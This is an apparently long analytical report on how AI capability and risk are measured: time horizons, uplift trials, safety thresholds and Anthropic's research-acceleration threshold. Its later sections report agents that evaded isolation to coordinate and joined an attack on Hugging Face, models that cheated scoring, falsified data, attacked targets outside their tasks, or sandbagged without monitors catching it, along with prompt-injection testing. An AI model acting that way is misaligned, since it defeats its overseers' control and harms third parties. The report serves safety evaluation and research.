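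The overall success rate can also rise without any improvement in the model. If staff learn what agents do well and three-quarters of the tasks become easy, the original model's rate rises from 40% to 55%.

OpenAI's September report contains evidence for both effects. Staff were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. But two of the kinds of work that grew most between January and August, technical help and monitoring training runs, had the highest success rates in November. OpenAI could separate these effects by publishing monthly rates for each kind of work within each range of task lengths, or by giving old and new models the same sample of past requests.

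Without such data, the case for slow growth is weaker than the case for a low level. Naam also says that OpenAI updated its methodology between September and November, so a trend drawn from the two reports could partly reflect that change.

### Tasks that require judgement

Automatic scoring causes several of the problems with METR's suite, and Kinniment and colleagues tried to reduce its use with their judgement tasks. In one task, models designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

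Progress on METR's software tasks may carry over only weakly to choosing research directions. One possible reason is that developers can't easily reward a model for choosing a good direction, because people may need months to find out whether the choice was right.

The results of the evaluation-design task show a clear weakness in the models but not how fast they are overcoming it. If no model produces a useful design, METR can't measure improvement until it adds easier tasks or a scale that gives credit for partial success. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended work. He said that a fuller understanding would take much more research.

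Kapoor and his colleagues had already tested open-ended research in a different way. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they describe asking the researchers behind two unpublished papers to write down their main research questions. To answer the same questions, AI agents had six days, computing power and thousands of dollars in credit for using models. The team calls this a "shadow evaluation" because the agents follow the path of a real study. Since the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have found the results online or learned them in training.

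The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon abandoned them on the basis of poor or artificial data. When their own AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents left more than half of their credit unspent, even though their instructions encouraged them to use it.

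This study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were reading work by AI agents. The reviewers may also have preferred the approaches they had spent months developing. Even so, the agents' logs contain evidence of poor judgement that doesn't depend on the reviewers' taste. For example, the agents ignored explicit rules about the length of the paper and how to divide their time.

OpenAI's staff describe a similar division of labour, though it may be changing. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, researchers attributed all the central ideas they named to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers working on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, according to Infobae. Another said that his idea began to work well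 only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

These are a few people's recollections, and it is often hard to say who had an idea first. They are still useful because they describe help that a time horizon would not capture. A model could speed up research by suggesting one good change during a conversation, even if it could not finish a long project alone.

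### The expenditure horizon

METR has also proposed a measure based on money instead of task length. The Decoder's article on the proposal explains that an "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a model and a person achieve the same improvement. With a smaller budget, the model gets more done for the money, and with a larger one, the person does. In symbols, it is the budget x at which:

M(x) = H(x)

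M(x) is the improvement from spending x dollars on a model's work, and H(x) is the improvement from spending the same amount on human work. The spending includes human labour, running the model and computing power for experiments.

This measure has the advantage over a pass-or-fail test of giving a model credit for a small improvement and counting an expensive success for less than a cheap one. It also matches a pattern METR had seen in earlier tests, in which agents made quick progress on cheap, simple problems but fell behind people as budgets grew.

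METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two through 82 recorded improvements. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the work behind each improvement. Both estimates came to about 16 hours of human work for a 1% speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. The two contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

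The models started from a record set in March 2026, by which time volunteers had already found most of the improvements. Each run had a budget of up to $10,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be chance variation. GPT-5.5 achieved a speed-up of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

At METR's estimated cost, people would need about $3,750 to match Opus 4.8's 1.5% improvement. With the full $10,000, they would achieve about 4%. The model was therefore competitive only on a small budget. METR estimates that the human work on the whole project was worth about $250,000, or about ten months of full-time work at the assumed wage. The highest expenditure horizon is just over 1% of that amount.

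The horizon is sensitive to the human cost, which is very uncertain. If a 1% speed-up costs $5,000 of human work, a model that stops improving at 1.5% has an expenditure horizon of about $7,500 instead of $3,750. METR's estimate may also be too low for the later stages of the project, when the easiest improvements were gone. In that case, the comparison understates the models' performance, because they started from an almost finished design.

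The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project. He praised one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 but considered most of the others minor adjustments to settings. The models also tried to cheat, for instance by switching off parts of the training process shortly before the finish, which would improve the measured time without improving the training method.

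The speedrun is a real project with a long record of human work, but it has a clear goal and an automatic score, so it can't show how well models would choose what to optimise. The study also left out models released since Opus 4.8, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which may have longer expenditure horizons.

The biggest omission is people and models working together, as they usually do in AI research. In theory, people who know when to use a model should get more from a given budget than either could alone. But AI tools slowed developers down in METR's first developer trial, which is a reason not to assume this. To measure the combined effect, METR would need an experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI models, which it considers valuable but hard to organise.

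## How the results become safety judgements

To turn a measurement into a decision, developers describe a threat, set a threshold for how much a model may contribute to it, collect evidence about where the model falls relative to that threshold, allow a margin for error, and then choose safeguards.

Suppose a developer decides that it can't accept a model that raises a novice's chance of making a known biological weapon by 10 percentage points or more. Its uplift trial finds a gain of 3 points, with an interval from −4 to +9. The whole interval is below 10, but only just, and the volunteers were probably less determined than a real attacker. To allow for such differences, the developer might require the whole interval to be below 5 points. This model would fail that test, so the developer would add safeguards, such as filters for dangerous requests and tighter security around the model's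 files.

The trial result is only one input to this decision. The 10-point limit depends on how many people might attempt an attack and how much harm a success would do, and the 5-point limit depends on how far the developer trusts the trial. Two people can therefore accept the same trial result and disagree about whether the model needs safeguards.

A developer can also build in a margin by setting an early warning threshold below the level it considers dangerous, which gives it time to prepare safeguards. METR could therefore agree with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low while thinking that the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

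### Threshold definitions

The best-known safety policies are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies revise them often, so the table gives the date of each version. The July 2026 entry for Anthropic follows the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

| Policy | Threat | Threshold |
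|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such a weapon |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI R&D acceleration | Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI, April 2025 ("High") | Biological or chemical weapons | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat |
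| OpenAI, April 2025 ("High") | AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 ("Critical") | AI self-improvement | The model can fully automate AI research, or makes a generation of progress take a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons | The model helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
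| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI R&D acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

Most of these thresholds concern uplift. "Counterfactual" assistance, for example, is help beyond what people could get without the model. Full automation of research concerns autonomous capability, but none of the definitions in the table includes a time horizon in hours.

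OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, each new model's assessment includes all the help AI has added since 2021, so small increases over several models can't add up unnoticed. But a 2026 trial that gives its control arm today's internet doesn't measure the improvement over 2021 tools, since much of what AI models have contributed may already be online.

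Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" let the company decide how large the effect must be. Anthropic's factor of 2 is more precise, though people can still disagree about how to measure progress and which earlier period to compare it with.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, lists human uplift studies as one suitable way to evaluate them, along with question sets, task-based tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Developers choose the methods that suit the risk, so the code doesn't oblige them to run an uplift study.

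The code requires a safety margin but doesn't specify its size. Developers who sign the code must allow for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, for improvements after testing, and for safeguards that work less well than expected.

### Three uses of evidence

A developer can use evidence to show that a model is below or above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is a gain of 5 percentage points in novices' success rate. A trial with an interval from −2 to +3 is evidence that the model is below the threshold, and one with an interval from +8 to +20 is evidence that it is above. An interval from −10 to +7, like the one for the core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial, shows neither. In that case, the developer can act as if the model were above the threshold.

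#### Below the threshold

Showing that a model is below a threshold is the hardest of the three, because a low score doesn't always mean the model lacks the ability. The testers may have failed to elicit it, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately done badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it rated the model High for biological and chemical weapons but not Critical, the next level up. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help.

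thezvi, who reviewed OpenAI's system card, reports that scores on the High-level biology tests had fallen slightly since GPT-6 Astra and that scores on the Critical-level tests had risen slightly. The outside evaluators disagreed with one another. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found a mixture of improvements and regressions, and two leading experts thought the model was weak overall at coming up with threats.

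Thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra noticed it was being tested and held back. The suspicion is reasonable, because OpenAI reported more signs of such awareness in this model than in its predecessor. But a model can recognise a test without holding back, and the evaluators' results could also differ because they used different tests. Thezvi doubts that the model belongs at Critical but isn't sure. OpenAI has begun preparing for a Critical model by developing four attack scenarios to guide its safeguards.

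Tests that models nearly always pass are no use for this purpose either. In late 2025, a thread quoted in *wunan's Shortform* pointed out that models scored close to the maximum on all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability. The scores gave the company almost no evidence that a model wouldn't dramatically accelerate research, though they couldn't prove that it would. The same system card reported that heavy users of the model gave a median estimate of 2x for their own uplift and a mean of more than 3x. Wunan did not believe these estimates, because METR's first developer trial had shown that people can overestimate how much AI helps them.

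METR concluded in May that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion about the risk from automated research, though that conclusion may still have been correct. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private evidence the argument relied on: internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for acceleration and a staff survey.

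#### Above the threshold

OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement. Astra was the first model OpenAI had released publicly with that rating. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, did not reach High.

Thezvi describes five tests behind the judgement:

- finding out why failed OpenAI research experiments had gone wrong
- writing a program that does a calculation faster than an existing one on an OpenAI chip
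- reducing the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy
- improving an already trained model within a fixed budget of time and computing power
- training a model on data from machine-learning competitions

The third test produced what thezvi calls a huge jump. He doesn't think these tests alone give a good picture of the model, but considers them sufficient when combined with OpenAI's experience of using it.

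All five tests measure what the model does alone, while the April 2025 definition of High is about how much it helps researchers. In the internal poll, nearly all the researchers preferred OpenAI's latest model to a mid-career engineer. This is more direct evidence because the question closely matches the definition, but a poll of preferences can't measure how much research the model adds.

The different ratings for Astra and Sol also depend on which measure OpenAI uses. The two models scored very close together on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index but far apart on several other tests. A general index averages across many skills, so it may hide differences in the ones that matter for AI research.

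OpenAI released the model despite its High rating. The company increased its monitoring, limited access to the less restricted versions and strengthened containment for internal training and testing. OpenAI warns that a model could tamper with test results, plant weaknesses in research software or mislead researchers about experiments. Such changes might look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm, but later weaken the safety of future models. Thezvi credits OpenAI for admitting that Astra had reached the threshold, but doubts that the safeguards would be enough if the danger were real.

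#### Neither can be shown

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards its policy required for a model that could significantly help novices make weapons. The company could no longer rule out that the model was that capable, though it had not established that it was.

When Anthropic decided whether Claude Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards, its evidence included a trial in which participants spent up to two days writing plans to acquire a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic's risk modelling suggested that a ratio of up to 2.8 would add little danger and that one of 5 or more would add a lot. The result was below both figures, but too close to 2.8 for a small trial to show that the true ratio was below it. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller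 model with a ratio of 1.7.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate software. It treated the system as High for biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

Precaution is sensible when leaving out needed safeguards could contribute to a mass killing and adding unnecessary ones mostly inconveniences legitimate users. But filters block some useful biology questions, and a developer that has already installed them has less reason to pay for a trial that would show whether they were necessary. The developer will still need evidence that a model is below the next threshold.

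### From a time horizon to a risk judgement

METR has used time horizons mainly to argue that models were below a dangerous level. It compares a model's horizon, plus a margin, with the horizon that a particular threat would require.

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions one such assessment, of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research or by copying itself outside human control. It thought the same of the models OpenAI was likely to develop over the next six months, unless progress broke sharply from the trend. Assessing future models matters because a company may use a new model internally for months before outsiders can test it.

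A simplified version of the calculation starts from the model's horizon of 173 minutes, or about 2.9 hours. METR estimates that the choice of tasks often changes a horizon by a factor of 2, so a cautious estimate is 5.8 hours. If horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 2.8 in six months, which raises the estimate to about 16 hours. The developer would then have a tenfold margin if the threat required a horizon of 167 hours, or a month of full-time work, but only a 2.5-fold margin if it required 40 hours.

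Three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of 12 hours. The same allowances raise that to about 68 hours, which is above the 40-hour requirement and below the 167-hour one by a factor of only 2.5. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours, and a lower bound can't show that a model is below some level. METR's time-horizon argument therefore became much weaker in early 2026, before anyone had shown that the threats were real.

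The least certain number in the calculation is the time horizon a model would need to carry out a threat. No model is known to have copied itself and survived for long outside human control, so METR can't calibrate this figure against past cases. It has to consider what the threat would involve, such as obtaining money and computing power, and judge how long similar work would take people.

METR's tasks are tidier than real work, so a model will usually do worse in practice than its horizon suggests. This known bias would be a serious flaw if METR were trying to show that a model could do something dangerous, but it adds to the margin of safety when METR argues that a model can't.

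The argument works less well for AI R&D acceleration, because models can speed up research without doing it alone, as they mostly have at Anthropic. A limit on autonomous work is therefore weak evidence of how much models can speed people up. METR now combines several kinds of evidence. Its 2025 plan for assessing whole companies included real-world effects, capability tests, extrapolation and information requested from developers.

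### From uplift to risk

Getting from uplift to risk is no simpler. Active Site's laboratory trial suggested that models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Suppose an attack consists of five independent steps, all of them essential, and a model multiplies the chance of success at each by 1.4. The chance of completing the attack is the product of the five chances, so the model multiplies it by:

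1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4

The two ends of the interval give very different answers:

0.74⁵ ≈ 0.2 and 2.62⁵ ≈ 123

On these assumptions, the trial's results are consistent with the model either cutting a novice's chance of completing the attack by about 80% or raising it 123-fold.

The ratio for the whole attack also leaves out how likely success was to begin with. The table applies a ratio of 1.4 at each step to three initial probabilities of success.

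| Success at each step without the model | With the model | Whole attack without the model | Whole attack with the model | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 0.03% | 0.17% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 70% | 3% | 17% | 137 |
| 70% | 98% | 17% | 90% | 736 |

All three cases have a ratio of 5.4, but the last has more than 500 times as many extra successes as the first. The success rate without the model also limits the ratio, since no success rate can exceed 100%. A ratio of 2.62 is possible only if fewer than 38% of people succeed without the model, so the 123-fold increase requires each step to have an unaided success rate that low.

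The assumption that the steps are independent is also doubtful. In Active Site's trial, people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at others. If exactly the same people succeeded at all five steps, the whole attack would be no harder than a single step, and the ratio would be 1.4 instead of 5.4. Multiplying the ratios for the trial's three core tasks gives between 1.6 and 1.7, but the observed ratio for completing all three was 0.79. Very few people completed all three, so chance could account for much of the difference.

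Raising the ends of the interval to the fifth power also assumes that the true ratio is the same at every step. If the ratios varied independently, high ones would partly offset low ones, and the range for the whole attack would be roughly 1.3 to 22. The right width is probably between those of the two ranges, because some errors, such as testing unusually capable volunteers, affect every step, while others affect only one.

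An attack also includes steps that the trial left out, such as buying materials without attracting attention, and a model may not help with those. If hardly anyone can complete one of them, a large improvement at the other steps produces almost no additional attacks.

Even the correct ratio for a whole attack would not measure the change in danger. A simple formula for that is:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm from each success

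The risk of an attack depends on how many people attempt one, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a success causes. An uplift trial provides evidence only about the second factor. A model might also increase the number of attempts by persuading more people that an attack is feasible, or increase the harm by helping them choose a more dangerous weapon. Safeguards and police work could reduce all three factors. A ratio of 1.4 on laboratory tasks therefore can't be read as a 40% or a fivefold increase in danger.

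### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

The most public dispute about a threshold concerns the one in Anthropic's policy on AI research. As Cotra summarises it, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if that pace is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

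Anthropic's position changed within three months.

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports publicly that AI has sped up its research, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| September | The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| Early November | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast as before |
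| 9 November | The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 judges that this model has not met the threshold, but calls the assessment uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private August figures, which is 0.03 below the threshold of 2. That difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements, so the evidence could not show whether the company was above or below the threshold.

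Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the seemingly conflicting statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about the whole company. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it had reached its conclusion "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The policy allows this because its first condition covers progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed.

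Cotra had concluded four days earlier that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR, but had no part in its assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. She reads METR's estimate of a doubling as meeting the first condition, and its judgement that AI caused most of the acceleration as meeting the second.

#### Objections to the doubling

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the test scores can be read differently, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually produce a one-off jump in ability. If the analysis allows for this jump, progress since October 2025 has been only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

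METR's own checks do not rule this out. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do. Thezvi, who generally accepts METR's finding, also sees some chance that the change in trend partly reflects Anthropic catching up with OpenAI.

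The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. METR said that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Rodriguez also reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the comparison between companies using public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced.

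Shlegeris is right that Ord's objection doesn't refute METR's overall judgement, but a reader who sees only the public scores can reasonably arrive at 1.4 or 1.9. Tadepalli's check helps because others can repeat it, though it can't show how much of the acceleration came from AI.

METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had an earlier period of faster progress, the ratio under the policy would be lower than METR's. But AI was probably already contributing something in 2025, which would have raised the rate in METR's comparison period and made its ratio too low.

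The second difficulty is how much of the doubling AI must have caused. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast, which is not strictly a doubling. But the policy requires only that the doubling be plausibly attributable to AI, and METR's estimate seems enough for that.

These objections all concern observed progress, so they are weaker against Anthropic's own determination, which is based on what the company expects from models that outsiders have not seen.

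#### What a doubling would imply

Cotra argues that to double the pace of overall progress, AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of 2. Progress comes partly from more computing power for training and partly from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply the whole increase. They must arrive three times as fast if they used to account for half of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they accounted for two-thirds. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.

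Finding better methods requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra gives the two equal weight in a Cobb–Douglas function. The rate of discovery then rises with the square root of researchers' work, so making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much work. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She therefore puts the speed-up needed today at perhaps 10 times, which she notes is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported.

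The agreement between the two figures is less meaningful than it looks, because METR considered the staff's answers very weak evidence and Cotra's result depends heavily on her assumptions. If researchers' work had an exponent of two-thirds instead of a half, the first estimate would fall from 4–9 to about 3–5. If overall progress were only 1.4 times as fast, as Ord suggests, better methods would need to arrive 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which would take about 3 times as much work with Cotra's original exponent. Cotra calculated what a doubling would imply, so her result isn't evidence that the doubling happened.

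#### What Anthropic did next

Sam McCandlish is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he said the company's own analysis would cover new safety and security measures and the company's compliance with its policy.

According to Rodriguez, Anthropic had planned that by the time it reached the threshold, its models would be much harder to steal and it would be monitoring everything that happened in its own AI development. In the 10 November filing, it committed only to evaluating the implications.

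On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further measures. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei also wants the US Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on all leading developers.

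Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original training schedule and can't tell whether Anthropic is keeping to the new one. The company also decides for itself which research counts as safety work. These criticisms are fair, particularly because much research could serve both safety and other purposes. Tech Trenches concedes that some delay probably occurred, because Anthropic had mentioned one in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The six METR employees who have had internal access since October may be able to check how the company applies the 14-day rule, if their access extends to records of how it uses its newest models.

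## What neither measurement covers

Uplift trials and time horizons measure ability but not disposition, meaning what a model tends to do when a task leaves it a choice. A model that can break into a company's network may never try unless someone asks, while a weaker model may try whenever it gets stuck.

Evaluators have good reason to start with ability, since a model that can't do something dangerous won't do it, whatever its disposition. But once a model can cause serious harm, a safety judgement also depends on how it behaves.

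### The Hugging Face incident

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must attack a piece of software through a specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

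Faults in the test made many of these agents' tasks impossible, and they looked for a general way to trick the scoring program. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. A time horizon could have shown that they were capable of such an attack, but not that they would choose to take part.

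A time horizon also describes one agent working alone. At OpenAI, the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some ran experiments that risked their own tasks but produced information for the rest. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. METR counts a project that many workers could divide as a set of short tasks, which is reasonable for measuring difficulty. But hundreds of agents can also divide an attack, so a short horizon for each agent does not limit what the group can do.

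The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their data also missed a small fraction of the activity. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, and those dates excluded earlier incidents during training.

### Tests of disposition

Developers and governments now test models' dispositions directly, but the results depend heavily on the situation. After the incident, OpenAI planted an easier target outside the assigned task in some of the hardest ExploitGym problems. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning effort, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

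The two models ranked the other way round in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, where Astra completed an attack on open-source software outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. In one comparison, such behaviour fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. A developer can write careful instructions for its own tests but can't count on every customer to do the same.

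OpenAI also had both models redo the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, which is closer to ordinary work. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. But the monitor relied partly on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to mention its misbehaviour there. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

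Tests with several agents are at an early stage. In one, OpenAI gave models access to a simulated message board containing improper instructions. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI has noticed agents working for the same user communicating with one another, but has not yet measured how readily they do so. An evaluator could give the same project and total budget to one agent, ten agents and a hundred agents, and record how far each group got and which rules it broke.

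### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that this September 2025 model showed such awareness about 13% of the time, by challenging the testers or refusing to answer. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, later counted the suspicions that models expressed in their reasoning during its tests for deception and sabotage.

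| Model | Test | Runs with signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's replay of staff coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's replay of staff coding tasks | 9.6% |

The newer model was more suspicious in both tests, and OpenAI has since reported further signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra was much less suspicious in the replay of real work than in Apollo's tests. Models suspected a test 0.76% of the time even in the original coding sessions, which were real.

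These figures leave out cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. Anthropic looked for this unstated awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the internal patterns associated with recognising a test. The model then mentioned tests less often and in some cases behaved worse, though still at least as well as earlier Claude models. Awareness of being tested therefore explained some but not all of its good behaviour.

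OpenAI found that Astra, when told to sandbag (deliberately do badly on a test), could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect it. This shows that the model could hide an ability, but not that it does so without instructions.

The possibility still weakens a finding that a model is below a threshold. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its test runs and, in the worst case, deliberately fails all of them. If those runs were otherwise as hard as the rest, its true success rate would be:

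true rate = measured rate ÷ (1 − a)

If the measured rate is 20% and awareness is 50.6%, Apollo's highest figure, the true rate could be as high as 40%. A threshold of 30% would then fall between the measured rate and the worst case. Unexpressed awareness would raise the worst case further.

Evaluators would probably notice a model that deliberately failed half its runs, because it would fail easy tasks that older models nearly always pass. They would find it harder to notice a model that held back only on the most dangerous tasks, where they expect failures anyway. Holding back doesn't undermine a finding that a model is above a threshold, because, cheating aside, a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one.

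Tests of how a model tends to behave are also harder to interpret when the model can tell it is being tested. Apollo had three days to test Astra and concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. A model that misbehaves in a simulation might behave better in reality, but the UK institute points out that other companies' models have wrongly called real systems simulations and then acted outside their instructions.

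Anthropic's method could help with ability tests too. If a model's scores rose when evaluators suppressed its recognition of tests, the original scores were too low. Evaluators could also build more tests from real past work, since Astra seemed less likely to recognise these as tests. A long uplift trial may have a similar advantage, since the model receives questions from people with a real project.

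### Repeated attempts

A low average success rate can be reassuring only if attackers can't simply try again. If each attempt has a chance of success p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
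| 5% | 40% | 92% | nearly 100% |

Attempts by the same model are often not independent, because it may repeat the same mistake every time. Suppose a model has an average success rate of 5% on 100 tasks. The number it can solve at least once in 50 attempts depends on how that average arises:

| Success rates behind the 5% average | Tasks solved at least once in 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| 5% on every task | about 92 |
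| 50% on 10 tasks, 0% on the other 90 | 10 |
| 100% on 5 tasks, 0% on the other 95 | 5 |

GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always passed another third, so real models' repeated attempts at a task are probably neither fully independent nor certain to end the same way. Dependence between attempts can also help an attacker. At OpenAI, the agents shared what they had learned from failures, which could make later attempts more likely to succeed.

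Repetition is only useful to someone who can tell which attempt worked. A successful break-in is usually obvious, but checking whether a new biological design works may take months of laboratory work. Each attempt must also be affordable. In a test of attacks on a simulated company network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Fifty runs at that price would cost $8,400. A real company might notice the first few failures and block further attempts, but an attacker could instead make one attempt on each of many companies.

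Time horizons don't show these rare successes because they are set at a 50% success rate. The curve METR first fitted for Claude Opus 4.5 predicts a 20% success rate on tasks nearly 11 times as long as the model's horizon. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts would be 89%. The calculation is only a warning, because it extrapolates to tasks that would take people more than 50 hours, longer than any in the suite METR used.

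Rare misbehaviour is just as easy to miss. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. If Apollo had done only 100 runs, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. At that rate, a million runs under the same conditions would produce about 1,700 cases. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained the harm that falsification would cause, and Astra falsified nothing, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 150 in a million.

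Evaluators already report success rates over repeated attempts when they test safeguards. Gray Swan, a security company, tried to redirect models with harmful instructions hidden in other material. Its estimated chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Ability tests could report success rates for each task in the same way, so readers could see whether more attempts would help.

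### Delay

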